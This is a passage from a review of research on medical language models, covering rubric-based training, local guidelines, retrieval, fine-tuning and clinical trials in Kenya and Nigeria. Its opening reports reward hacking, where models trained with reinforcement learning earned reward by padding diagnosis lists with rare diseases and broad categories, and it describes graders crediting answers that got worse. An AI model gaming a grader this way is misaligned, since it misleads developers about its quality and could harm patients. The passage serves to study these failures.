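On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8% before training, 10.6% with ordinary GRPO and 13.0% with MetaRubric. Removing the checks for content and evidence lowered the MetaRubric score by 1.2 points. But a variant of GRPO without any of MetaRubric's changes reached 13.3%, and each result comes from a single training run. The content checks may well help, but these results are weak evidence that they do. The same grader also produced all three scores, so they could share the same error.

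Models can also exploit a grader by giving vague answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to diagnose diseases from a patient's history and descriptions of tissue under a microscope. The model lists possible diagnoses and gets a higher reward if the right one comes early in a short list. The researchers found that models earned extra reward by adding rare diseases to every list and by naming broad categories that matched many diseases. Models also listed some diagnoses that were impossible for the patient's sex.

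Their repair subtracts 0.3 from the reward when a diagnosis is impossible or too vague. The grader detects vagueness by comparing each diagnosis with the wrong ones that doctors considered in the original case. If the patient has one type of lymphoma and the doctors ruled out three others, "lymphoma" matches all four and is too vague to earn credit. Only 384 of the 959 training cases listed such alternatives, so the vagueness check couldn't work in the rest.

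The trained model's first list included the right diagnosis in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.3% for an untrained model more than four times its size. Hua and colleagues compared different ways of awarding points for the list but kept the penalty throughout, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalty.

How precise a diagnosis should be also depends on the setting. A hospital pathologist needs to identify the type of lymphoma because the choice of treatment depends on it. A nurse seeing a child at a clinic without a laboratory may be right to record "severe illness with fever, cause unknown" and refer the child. A penalty for vague diagnoses that suits the hospital could teach a model to guess when it is used in the clinic.

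These repairs address different problems, so a developer could combine them. A stronger grader or MetaRubric's checks should reduce credit for tests an answer never mentions. They won't stop a model from ordering tests the clinic can't do. Preventing that requires a penalty or a failure clause.

### Small models and model judges

The models in these experiments have about 2 to 32 billion parameters, and companies' main models are probably much larger. Larger models may need less help to recognise an emergency, but they may also be better at finding what a grader rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues saw undeserved credit rise by similar amounts at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a moderate increase in size didn't solve the problem.

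Language models also did nearly all the judging. Hua and colleagues had one human expert check 50 cases, and the expert's results were close to those of the model judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its main judge. On answers that physicians had already graded, the judge's agreement with individual physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Physicians' average agreement with each other was 0.65.

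The measured fall in appropriateness under the standard reward depends heavily on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 8 points with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader. The researchers also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answer, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts.

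| Untrained model compared with | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on added-up points | 66% | 94% |
| Model trained with ProRubric | 33% | 80% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model less often when ProRubric replaced the standard reward. But they disagreed about whether training with ProRubric was better than no training, which is what a clinic choosing between the two models would most want to know. Clinicians could help settle this by comparing the same pairs of answers without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote each answer.

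## Supplying the setting when the model is used

The same trained model may advise a nurse at a rural clinic, a radiologist in Lille and a care worker in Leeds. It cannot learn from training rewards which drugs each site has in stock this week, but it can get such facts at the time of use from instructions, documents, the patient's record or the user's replies. These all add text to the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged, whereas the alternative is to retrain the model for each site.

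### Instructions

The easiest method, which Penda relied on, is to describe the setting in the prompt. For the rural clinic, the prompt might say that it has rapid malaria tests but no laboratory. Staff can edit that sentence on the day the tests run out. Instructions work best when they state the relevant facts. "Follow the French guideline" leaves out what the guideline recommends, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

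When a prompt doesn't name a guideline, models often follow US advice even where local advice differs. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) used 30 invented patients for whom US advice on brand and spine imaging conflicted with a guideline from France, Britain, Canada or a European society. In suspected stroke, for example, US protocols favour a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding, while French ones favour an early MRI. The study tested OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in March and April 2025. When the prompt named no guideline, each model gave the US answer for 27 of the 30 patients. When the cases were translated into French, the models still gave it for 24 to 26.

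Those answers aren't necessarily wrong, since the prompts hadn't named a guideline. But when the prompt did name one, the models got 77–87% of cases right for American guidelines and only 30–37% for others.

In *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in China. In November 2025 they gave four models 562 practice questions for a Chinese exam in radiation oncology. They switched off web search and told the models to follow Chinese practice. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max got 86.3% right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 82.6% and GPT-5 75.1%. Translating the questions into English raised GPT-5's score by only one point, so language wasn't the main problem.

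The researchers could classify 76 of GPT-5's 140 mistakes from its explanations, and they attributed 49 of the 76 (64.5%) to guidelines or statistics from outside China. For example, GPT-5 gave the US figure for head and neck tumours, under 5% of cancers, when the Chinese answer was 5–10%. The 64.5% may be slightly high. In one of the 49 cases, GPT-5 gave a radiotherapy dose of 40–45 gray for an early testicular cancer that Chinese doctors treat with 20–30 gray. The higher dose came from protocols for high-risk or recurrent disease, so GPT-5 may have misclassified the patient's disease rather than relied on non-Chinese guidelines.

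### Local guidelines and drug lists

In retrieval, software searches a collection, such as national guidelines or the pharmacy's drug list, and adds to the prompt the passages that best match the question. The model then doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Bazerbachi and colleagues tested the models with web search, and then with the complete guideline attached. The table shows how often the models followed the 30 guidelines from outside the US.

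| | DeepSeek R1 | o3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline named | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| Named, with web search | 50% | 80% | 63% |
| Complete guideline attached | 87% | 90% | 80% |

The researchers used the companies' chat websites for the web searches and attachments, but had asked the earlier questions through a programming interface. The websites may add their own instructions, so the comparison isn't exact, but this difference is unlikely to explain such large gains.

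Someone had also chosen the right document for each case. In a clinic, the software has to find that document itself, and a search for "fever in a child" may return a guideline written for another country or for a large hospital. Li and colleagues add that retrieval needs good material about the setting, which is hard to get for low-resource regions and less widely spoken languages. The rural clinic's drug list may exist only on paper. If the list is on a computer but a month out of date, the model may confidently recommend a drug that ran out last week.

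A model that can recognise a recommendation may not apply it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, covering nine countries and regions and two international bodies. Software wrote a conversation around each recommendation. In one test, a model read the conversation and had to identify the recommendation and the title of its source guideline. In the other, the model had to complete the conversation, and a grader checked whether it followed the recommendation. The researchers tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. Here are the results for three of them, along with the range for all eight.

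| | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |
| All eight models | 71.1–89.6% | 3.6–29.7% | 21.8–63.2% |

The gap between identifying and following guidelines partly reflects the study's design. Spotting a recommendation already in the text is easier than producing it unprompted. The grader also looked for one particular recommendation in each conversation, so sensible advice from a different guideline could count as a failure. Still, 63% for the best model is low enough that a clinic shouldn't assume a model will apply a guideline just because it can describe it.

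The low scores for titles also matter because staff can't easily tell when advice comes from another country's guideline if the model can't identify the source. Retrieval helps because the software can show staff the document it used.

### The patient's record

A system connected to the patient's record can copy their age, medicines and test results into the prompt, so staff don't have to type them. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, published in March 2026, physicians reviewed 1,469 visits to Penda's clinics between July and September 2024. GPT-4o's advice, based on the notes from each visit, agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a recommendation that the reviewers thought could harm the patient. They rated 37 of these as major concerns.

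The most common problems were unsuitable drugs (54 responses) and failing to mention an important possible diagnosis (37). Only three of the potentially harmful responses were unsuitable for the patient's culture or circumstances. So most of the potential harm came from ordinary medical mistakes, which a better description of the clinic wouldn't have prevented.

The review also found 50 responses with made-up or inaccurate content, including some that misread the patient's record. GPT-4o expanded "FGC", a note that the patient's general condition was fair, as "female genital circumcision". It stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the notes didn't mention hydration. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, though this is ordinary at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A developer could add a list of local abbreviations, tell the model to treat blanks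 as unknown, and state the altitude, but only after someone notices each problem.

Extra information can also distract a model from better evidence. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 180 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from a German hospital between December 2024 and March 2025. The models made the right diagnosis 10.6% of the time from the image alone, and 24.0% of the time when they were also given the patient's age, sex and main complaint. However, the added information also turned some right answers wrong, and the models often based their diagnosis on the symptoms and made little use of the image.

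The prompt with patient details also named the type of scan, so the details may not account for the whole improvement. The models are also old and were wrong three-quarters of the time even with this information, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. A developer should still test for the same problem. If the instructions for the rural clinic state that malaria is common, a model might keep recommending malaria treatment after a negative rapid test. The developer can check for this by changing only the test result and comparing the answers.

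### Questions to the user

If a fact isn't in the instructions, the documents or the record, the system has to ask for it. Training can reward useful questions, but a developer still has to decide when the system should ask them. The nurse can say in one word whether the clinic has a laboratory, but shouldn't have to repeat it for every patient. The system could ask once, store the answer and add it to later prompts. It could ask again every week about facts that change, such as drug stocks.

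That leaves the consultation for questions about the patient, such as whether the family could come back tomorrow if the child gets worse. The answer could change the treatment threshold, so asking is worth a few seconds even in a busy clinic.

Asking the user doesn't work when they don't know the answer or don't want to give it. A parent at home probably can't say which tests the nearest clinic has, and a patient may be embarrassed to say they can't afford the bus. The system then needs to give advice that covers both possibilities, such as "go to the clinic now, and ask them to refer you if they can't do this test".

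### Further training on local data

Fine-tuning on a site's own notes or patients' questions changes the model itself, and can teach it things that are hard to put into a prompt, such as how local patients describe their symptoms. It is a bad way to teach stock levels, because the developer would have to retrain the model after every delivery. Li and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks. Hospitals often can't share the fine-tuned model, because it may reveal some of the patient data it was trained on.

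Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing safety training. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) examined this risk with a popular collection of 100,000 questions that patients had asked doctors online. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 28% of the doctors' replies as relatively safe for patients. It also rewrote 45,000 of the replies, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the new versions.

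They then fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on different mixtures of unscreened replies and a safer set. The safer set combined the clinician-reviewed replies with others that software selected as similar in effect. For each model, the table shows the share of answers that a grader judged safe for patients and the HealthBench score.

| Share of training from the safer set | Llama: safe answers | Llama: HealthBench | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: HealthBench |
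|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3% | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8% | 86.3% | 33.0% |

The mixtures scored almost the same on HealthBench, but Llama gave nearly twice as many safe answers when trained on the safest mixture as when trained on the unscreened replies. These figures compare the mixtures with each other, so they don't measure how much safety each model lost from its starting point. They do show that a hospital should check its messages before training a model on thousands of them, even if its own doctors wrote them.

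Medical fine-tuning also has a mixed record on accuracy. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on text from clinical practice, most medical models did worse than general ones. The reasons included outdated base models and training data that came mainly from research papers, with little from patients' records. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models didn't beat several general ones, but cautioned that this doesn't prove fine-tuning is ineffective, because the general models were often newer or larger.

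Google's MedGemma is a partial exception. It often came second in the HIV test, and *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that it beat much larger general models on some medical image tasks. Its 4-billion-parameter version cost about 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in that comparison. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers, which helps with privacy. But medical training doesn't supply local knowledge. When Bazerbachi and colleagues ran MedGemma 1.5 4B on three of their own graphics cards, it followed only one of the 30 guidelines from outside the US when they asked in English, and five when they asked in French.

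### Context switching

Li and colleagues propose context switching, which would let one model adapt to changes in specialty, population, user or available data without retraining. For example, a model classifying a tumour would use microscope slides when it had them and blood tests and notes when it didn't. A model advising on drugs to prevent tuberculosis in people with HIV would take account of how common tuberculosis is locally and whether patients can get follow-up care.

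Suggested designs include mixtures of experts and systems of agents. In a mixture of experts, a component called a gate sends each case to the parts of the model that specialise in it. A skin complaint, for example, might go to one part trained on photographs and another trained on notes. In a system of agents, a supervising program divides the work among smaller programs, such as one that reads the patient's history and another that writes advice for the patient. Both designs can fail at the handover between parts or by sending a case to the wrong part.

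Li and colleagues report no experiment testing the proposal, and it overlaps with the methods above because they count prompting as an early form of context switching and retrieval as one way to achieve it. They also describe context switching as using existing knowledge flexibly, so it won't help if the model never learned a guideline properly, which may be the problem in the French and Chinese tests. A gate also can't respond to the lack of a laboratory unless its input indicates that there isn't one. A context-switching model would probably still need a stored description of the clinic and a way to look up its guidelines.

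### Whether stronger models will work it out

Some people would consider most of this effort temporary, because a capable enough general model will infer the setting from clues, as an experienced doctor does after a week in a new country. OpenAI's 2025 figures support this view. On the global health conversations in HealthBench Consensus, GPT-4o failed to adjust to the context 13.7% of the time, o3 6.2% and GPT-5 thinking 0.0%.

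That is a big improvement, though OpenAI was testing its own models on its own benchmark. The physicians who wrote the criteria worked from the same conversations that the models read, so the test can show whether a model uses a clue or asks for a missing fact, but not whether an answer fits facts about a clinic that never appear in the conversation. GPT-5 still got a quarter of the Chinese exam questions wrong even with the country stated, although that may have been a different version of the model.

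A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* by Krithik Viswanath and colleagues is also cited in favour of general models. Dennstädt reports in *Medicine*, for the German news site heise, that the team from NYU Langone Health in New York compared models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with two specialised tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better in all three evaluations, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of the scores. On US licensing exam questions, Gemini got 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On open-ended health conversations, the general models scored 77–88% and the specialised tools 61–63%.

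The third evaluation used real questions from physicians. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce it. According to Spichak (2026), the researchers published their rubric and some sample questions but not the full set.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) got the opposite result. In this study, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. The physicians did not know which system wrote each answer. The table shows how often they rated each system's answer more accurate, minus how often they rated it less accurate.

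| System | Wins minus losses on accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21 points |

OpenEvidence ran the survey, although researchers independent of the company analysed the results. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed it. Length may explain some of GPT-5.5's poor result, because its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

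The results may conflict partly because the questions came from different sources. Feng and colleagues note that the *Nature Medicine* team took its questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT. General models therefore won on questions from ChatGPT users, while OpenEvidence won on questions from its own users, who may go to it for the kind of question it handles well. How the answers were judged probably matters too. OpenEvidence also came out ahead when Feng and colleagues' physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, so its win didn't depend entirely on its own users' questions. In the *Nature Medicine* study, 12 physicians from one institution instead scored each answer separately against a rubric.

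The two studies provide little evidence about adapting to a setting, and neither result shows which product would suit a clinic in Kenya or a care home in Kent. All the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study worked in the US, and the questions were in English. The general models could also search the web, so both sides used retrieval.

The opposing view is that the deciding facts often aren't recorded, so no model can infer them. Suppose 100 clinics send the same message about a feverish child, and 70 of them have no laboratory. A model that sees only the message can't tell the clinics apart. If it must pick one plan, it will be right for at most 70 of them, however capable it is. It can do better only by asking whether the clinic has a laboratory, or by giving both plans and saying when to use each. A stronger model may notice more clues, such as the sender's job title or the drugs mentioned,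 but some messages will contain none.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. In the review of Penda's visits, 78% of the records described no constraint that called for adapted advice. The reviewers worked from the notes, so they couldn't have known about a constraint that no clinician wrote down, though most of those patients may have had none. A clinic could estimate this better by asking staff, after a sample of visits, which facts had decided the treatment, then checking how many of those facts the model had received.

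A model can sometimes learn unrecorded facts by asking. In Li and colleagues' example of the missed oncology referral, the record shows that the patient never saw the specialist, but not that they lacked transport or childcare. A good model could guess that something had prevented the visit and ask what it was. The clinic would then have to help the patient get to the specialist.

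## From benchmark scores to patient outcomes

Even a model with every relevant fact about a patient and a clinic can help only if somebody acts on its advice. Benchmark designers usually score only the answer and assume that users will ask a clear question, understand the reply and do what it recommends. Studies with patients and health workers show that a model with a good score can be much less helpful when these assumptions fail.

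### Task and outcome assumptions

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) sorts a benchmark's assumptions by the data needed to check them. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that users describe their symptoms as fully as the doctors who wrote the test cases. A developer can check this by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the benchmark. Outcome assumptions concern what happens outside the conversation, for example that patients take the advice or that staff approval goes along with better health. Even a well-designed benchmark can't verify these, because they depend on what people do afterwards.

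Suppose a benchmark includes the nurse's question about a feverish child, which states that the clinic has no laboratory. One task assumption is that a real nurse would mention this. One outcome assumption is that she would then give the recommended drug, and another is that the family would come back if the child got worse.

Raman and colleagues express the gap between performance in use and on the benchmark as a sum, with one term for each assumption. A developer can then rank the assumptions by how much performance drops when each one fails, and test the most important first.

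### A trial with members of the public

Their main example is a randomised trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Three physicians wrote the test questions and four others reviewed them. Models answered these questions alone, with all the facts in one message. In the trial itself, members of the public talked to a model and then gave their own answers about what the condition was and what to do, such as going to hospital or managing at home. The results for identifying the condition were:

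| Test | Right condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, doctors' complete account in one message | 95% |
| Model alone, patients' own account in one message | 83% |
| Patients' own account over several messages | 64% |
| Real users' final answers | 34% |

Raman and colleagues attribute 12 points of the fall to patients' wording and 19 to the back-and-forth, both task assumptions, and the last 30 to outcome assumptions, mainly that the user, not the model, makes the final decision. At least 47% of the model's right answers were lost at that last step (30 of 64 points). People using a model did no better than people without one.

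Accuracy fell less for the decision about what to do, from 56% to 44%. But a model that chooses the right level of care only 56% of the time when given all the facts needs to improve at that before anyone addresses how users talk to it.

The share of the drop attributed to each change depends on the order of the changes. Raman and colleagues changed the writer first and the number of messages second. If they had first spread the doctors' complete account over several messages, the score might have fallen by only 5 points, since the model would still end up with all the facts. Switching to patients' own accounts would then have lowered it by the other 26. In either order, the total drop is 31 points, from 95% to 64%.

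The near-even split between task and outcome assumptions also depends on introducing real users last. If users had acted on the model's answers to the doctors' complete accounts, the loss at that step might have differed from 30 points. Raman and colleagues call the method a rough way to rank assumptions and warn that the numbers from one trial may not apply elsewhere.

The models in Bean and colleagues' trial were probably not new, either. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications and found the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. If Bean and colleagues' trial is typical, its models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly, which could narrow both parts of the gap, but a developer would have to test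 them with people to find out.

### Fewer errors on record at Penda Health

Clinicians may use a model better than the public does, since they know what information matters and can spot bad advice. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya provide some of the fullest evidence on this.

Clinicians had to press a button to consult Penda's first tool. Obong'o and colleagues report that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, but some clinicians used it only for complex or unclear cases. Because a clinician who is confidently wrong won't ask for help, Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes an entry such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews the record and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

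*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compared nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
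| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-authored it. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Such random disagreement tends to make a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have produced these results. The panel saw only the notes, which is a more serious concern. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, while those without it wrote about 490. A fuller note can look like better care even if the patient got the same treatment, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where the note matters most.

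GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kinds of notes showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that the notes may have improved partly in ways that a language model rates highly, since another language model had been checking them during the visit.

The benefit also depended on management. For the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians who couldn't see them, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then appointed staff to coach their colleagues and showed each clinician how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

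Penda also phoned patients eight days later. With the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer.

### The trial of patient outcomes

Error rates in notes are a process measure, which records what staff did, while an outcome measure records what happened to the patient. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of outcomes at all 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

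The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers who didn't know each patient's group made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
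|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

The notes did improve. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher with the tool. The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

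### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds of failure were lower after the trial's analysis adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer. Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were split differently between the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

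An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| Failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from Clinic X, where failures are common for everyone. Individual clinicians can have a similar effect. One with many patients and many failures raises a group's raw failure rate a lot, but has less influence on an analysis that allows for differences between clinicians.

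The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it comes closer to comparing patients at the same clinic, but it is still uncertain. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a "23% decrease" in treatment failures and adds that it wasn't statistically significant. A reader could easily conclude that fewer patients with the tool had a treatment failure, when slightly more did.

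### What a rare outcome can show

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Few changes to a clinic visit would halve the failure rate. With about 100 failures in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 or more in roughly 15% of trials. The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. This result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but is consistent with either a modest benefit or none. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

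The low failure rate may partly reflect Penda's patients and standards. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, many of which clear up whatever the clinician does. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so there was less to improve than there might be at a poorly supervised rural clinic.

Fourteen days is also a short follow-up period. One Penda clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed the defect, his cold might still have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial like this one could have counted the visit as a success. Undiagnosed high blood pressure or diabetes can take years to do harm.

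Some of the clinicians without the tool in the trial had probably used it shortly before, because the 2025 study ended on 18 April and the trial began enrolling patients in the same network on 22 April. During the earlier study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, as they learned to avoid mistakes before an alert appeared. If they kept that skill after losing access, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit to clinicians who have never used it.

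### Whether staff followed the advice

Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the clinicians' decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified only 28% of the time. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results are closer to what a clinic would get by simply switching it on.

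During the first weeks of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Red alerts didn't display reliably at that stage, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A benchmark would have given the model credit for the advice either way.

Staff sometimes had good reason to ignore the tool. The first version suggested unavailable drugs and tests, called a local cough syrup an antibiotic, and gave advice on fluids for dehydration that differed slightly from the Kenyan protocol. Penda put local guidelines in the new version's prompt and used early feedback to stop it suggesting unavailable tests. But in the 2025 survey, one clinician still wanted it to include "locally available drugs", and others asked for closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines.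 Another clinician got red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered that survey, and all 36 said the tool improved their care. Nobody has reported how many of the ignored alerts in the trial recommended something the clinic couldn't provide. That count would help in choosing between improving the prompt, which is the remedy for such alerts, and coaching clinicians who ignore good advice.

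### Nigerian health workers and laboratory tests

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues compared clinicians' opinions of a tool with other evidence about the same patients. At two private clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas examined patients and wrote a care plan for each one. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the patient separately and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

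The study covered 660 visits. During the early weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the ratings use only the 491 later visits. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician hadn't ordered them.

The health workers liked the tool and used it. They changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

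After receiving the model's comments, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, which saves money, but they also added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that turned out negative. They didn't detect significantly more cases of the three conditions, and their treatment didn't match the test results any better.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought them closer to the physician's plan. This is evidence against the claim, often made by developers, that a human will catch a model's mistakes.

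Missing information explains part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The model's advice improved when Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

Patients never received the care in the health workers' plans, so the study can't show whether the tool would have changed their health. The physicians could be wrong too. The cases were also harder than these health workers would normally treat alone, and the workers said they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician.

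Both Penda studies relied on physicians reading notes to judge diagnoses and treatment plans. In Kano, ratings based on notes favoured the tool, while physicians who had met the patients saw little difference. Penda has different staff and a different tool, so its improvement may be real, but some of it may come from better-written notes.

### Whether process measures are still worth improving

Supporters of these tools can reply that better patient outcomes are too demanding a standard. Few primary care patients get seriously worse, and those who do may have skipped their medicine or lived in damp housing. A tool that helps more clinicians make the right diagnosis is worthwhile and should eventually benefit patients. Agweyu and colleagues make a version of this argument. They also estimate that the tool cost $0.04 per patient and that antibiotic spending fell by $0.15, excluding costs such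 as training and software.

Some harms, such as antibiotic resistance from overprescribing, also fall on people outside the study. A 14-day follow-up would not detect such harms, so counting unnecessary prescriptions is the better measure.

Outcome measures can mislead as well. In the 2025 Penda study, 7.9% of patients who got an inappropriate drug went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Patients apparently felt better served when they left with medicine. A developer who rewarded a model when patients didn't seek care elsewhere could teach it to overprescribe.

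The reply is convincing for process measures with a proven link to health. Giving oxygen to a baby who lacks it is worthwhile even if a trial is too small to measure how many lives it saves. The reply is much weaker for ratings of how complete a note is. In the Penda trial, ratings of notes improved, but the researchers found no clear change in antibiotic prescribing for fever, incorrect use of malaria drugs or treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were very small (only 59 patients got malaria drugs), so they don't prove that care stayed the same. They do suggest that evaluators should check pharmacy, laboratory and referral records for what staff did before they trust a reviewer's opinion of the note.

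### A sequence of tests

Running a trial for every tool would be slow and expensive. Raman and colleagues propose starting with a benchmark, then testing the task assumptions, and finally running studies with people to test the outcome assumptions that matter most. The sequence below adds two stages to theirs, based on the methods used in Kenya and Nigeria.

| Stage | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
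|---|---|---|
| Score answers to complete cases against a rubric | A model that gives bad advice even with all the facts | Whether users supply those facts |
| Use real messages from the site, including follow-up questions | A model that can't cope with missing or unclear information | Whether people act on the answers |
| Run the tool during live visits with its output hidden | Slow replies, constant alerts and advice the site can't follow | Whether staff would follow good alerts |
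| Let staff use the tool while a physician examines and treats every patient | A tool whose bad advice staff accept as readily as its good advice | Whether patients do better |
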